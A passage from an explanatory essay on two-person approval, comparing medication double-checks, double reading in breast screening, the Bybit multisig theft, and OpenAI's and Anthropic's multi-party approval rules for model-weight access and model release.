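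The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 3,296 of them and an independent check for only 36, or 1%. The other 231 had an incomplete check or none. Among these 3,563 doses, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase, so the study found no clear benefit. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

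For another 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to double-check, and they did so for about a quarter. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the double-checked doses, a difference that chance would not easily explain. Perhaps nurses ask for a check when they have a particular doubt, and their colleagues look carefully because of it. Or perhaps more careful nurses ask for more checks and would have made fewer errors anyway. The study can't separate these explanations because the checks weren't randomly assigned.

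Thirty-six independent checks are too few to show whether independent checking works. The study is more informative about how a double-checking rule works in practice on a busy ward, where nearly everyone followed the rule but almost nobody checked independently. An AI company that requires two signatures may likewise find that both people sign every form but only one of them really reviews the update.

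Other hospital studies do not settle whether double-checking reduces errors. In the systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues (2020) examined 13 such studies and rated three as good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often staff followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients, and only three explained whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

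A simulation gave more encouraging results. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) reports an exercise with planted errors, in which emergency and intensive-care nurses were randomly assigned to check alone or with a second nurse. Of those checking alone, 54% noticed a wrong vial, compared with 100% of those with a second nurse. For a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, the figures were 9% and 33%. The second nurse helped more with the wrong vial, which was easier to see. The trial was small. People in a simulation also probably expect something to go wrong, yet two thirds of the double-checks missed the wrong dose.

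Breast cancer screening is a better model for joint approval, because two specialists read the same X-ray images and a third person or a panel usually settles disagreements. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson, Stinton and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of records for 805,206 women in England. The first readers alone would have recalled 4.8% of the women for more tests. Recalling every woman flagged by either reader would have raised that to 6.2%, but after arbitration the screening centres recalled 4.1%. The second reader alone spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers that screening found, or about 9%.

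The second reader found more cancers, and arbitration reduced the number of recalls, roughly as the arithmetic predicts for a two-of-three rule. The extra cancers tended to be smaller and of lower grade, and some might never have caused harm, so the 9% increase in cancers found does not imply an equal increase in lives saved.

Two differences from the hospital ward probably matter. A radiologist can study the image itself, whereas a nurse in a primed check starts from a colleague's answer. Radiologists also learn from biopsies which of their suspicions were right, but a signatory who blocks an AI update seldom finds out whether she was wrong. An AI company could fairly easily give both signatories access to the model, but it would find it much harder to show them whether they were right to block an update.

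### A theft that several people approved

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit had kept the money in a wallet that released funds only when several people signed, so one dishonest or careless employee could not have emptied it alone.

The thieves tampered with the web interface that the signers used. It displayed a routine transfer, but the transaction they were approving gave the thieves control of the wallet. All the required signers approved it, including Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last.

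In Swain and Guttmann's terms, this was close to complete dependence. Any other signer looking at the false display that misled the first would probably have approved the transaction too. A signer who checked the transaction through a separate, trustworthy program could have seen what it did and refused to sign. The small devices that hold signing keys are meant to allow such a check, but they often display a complicated transaction as code that few people can read.

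Two signatures on a model update give no more protection than one if both signatories rely on the same misleading page. Suppose the safety officer and the head of security both open the company's release page, which shows the April version with all its tests passed, and both sign. An intruder or a software fault has put a different version behind that page. To catch the substitution, the head of security has to compare the files' hashes with those of the version the testers examined, on a computer that does not depend on the release page.

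This check takes minutes, has a definite answer, and doesn't require judging whether the April version is good enough to release. A company could leave that judgement to the safety officer alone and still require a second person to confirm that the version being released is the one she approved.

### Approval for access and approval for release

OpenAI and Anthropic both require more than one person's approval for certain security decisions. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists multi-party approval among the access controls for unreleased weights, alongside multi-factor login and detailed logs. Under its Preparedness Framework, access to models "may require additional approvals", and changes to critical infrastructure already require them.

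In a non-binding description of future safeguards from October 2024, Anthropic proposed multi-party authorisation and compulsory code review so that no one would have permanent, high-privilege access to model weights. An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get another employee's approval. The access would be temporary and as narrow as possible.

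When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls in place, including two-party authorisation for access to the model's weights. It described two-party authorisation as an established practice at other security-conscious organisations. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them, and the company would have a better chance of noticing. This limit still works if both approvers make a mistake, whereas a third approver might fail too. In its fuller report, Anthropic expected that its first implementation of the safeguards would "almost certainly not be perfect".

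A second approval helps protect against theft even if neither approver is especially perceptive. Someone who steals one engineer's password still needs a colleague to agree to the request. A dishonest engineer needs an accomplice, or at least someone who doesn't ask questions. The protection is weaker if the engineer can choose the approver, since he will choose a friend, so the system should assign one. Such controls can do only so much against a skilled insider. Anthropic changed its policy so that its security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.

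The table compares these security rules with the companies' rules for releasing models.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Multi-party approval for unreleased weights | Two-party authorisation |
| Change to infrastructure | Several people approve and review critical changes | Review by the security team, under the 2024 plan |
| Release of a model | Chief executive or his designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer for plans that follow from a Risk Report; unclear between reports |

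Some experts wanted two-person approval for releases as well. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) asked 92 people from AI laboratories, universities and civil society whether laboratories trying to build highly capable general AI should adopt each of 50 practices. Of the 92, 51 replied. One of the practices was dual control, under which at least two people would make critical decisions such as putting a model into use.

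On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each practice, and a majority agreed with 49 of the 50. Such broad agreement makes the survey a poor guide to how much dual control matters. Respondents could support all 50 practices without choosing between them, whereas a company has to decide whether a second signatory's time would be better spent on testing. The survey also predates the current rules at both companies.

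The arithmetic helps explain why a company might want two approvals for access but only one for release. Suppose that one access request in 10,000 is malicious and that approvers have the same error rates as before. A second approval is then worthwhile if a theft costs more than about 5,300 times as much as a wrongful refusal. If a refusal wastes an hour of an engineer's time, worth perhaps $100, that threshold is about $530,000, and stolen weights could easily cost a laboratory far more.

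Wrongly blocking a major release may cost millions of dollars in lost sales, and users go without a better model in the meantime. Reviewing an update is also harder than reviewing an access request, because the second approver has to weigh uncertain evidence about millions of future conversations and may know no more about it than the first. For an ordinary update that the company can quickly undo, one careful signatory may well be the better choice.

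This reasoning doesn't extend to publishing a model's weights. OpenAI requires several approvals before an employee can access unreleased weights, since a leak would be irreversible. Publishing them is just as irreversible and gives them to everyone, yet under Appendix B the chief executive or his designee alone can decide to do it, unless the board steps in. OpenAI staff would presumably still need multi-party approval to move the files. But the approvers would ordinarily check that the chief executive had authorised the release, and no published rule makes it their job to judge whether he should have.
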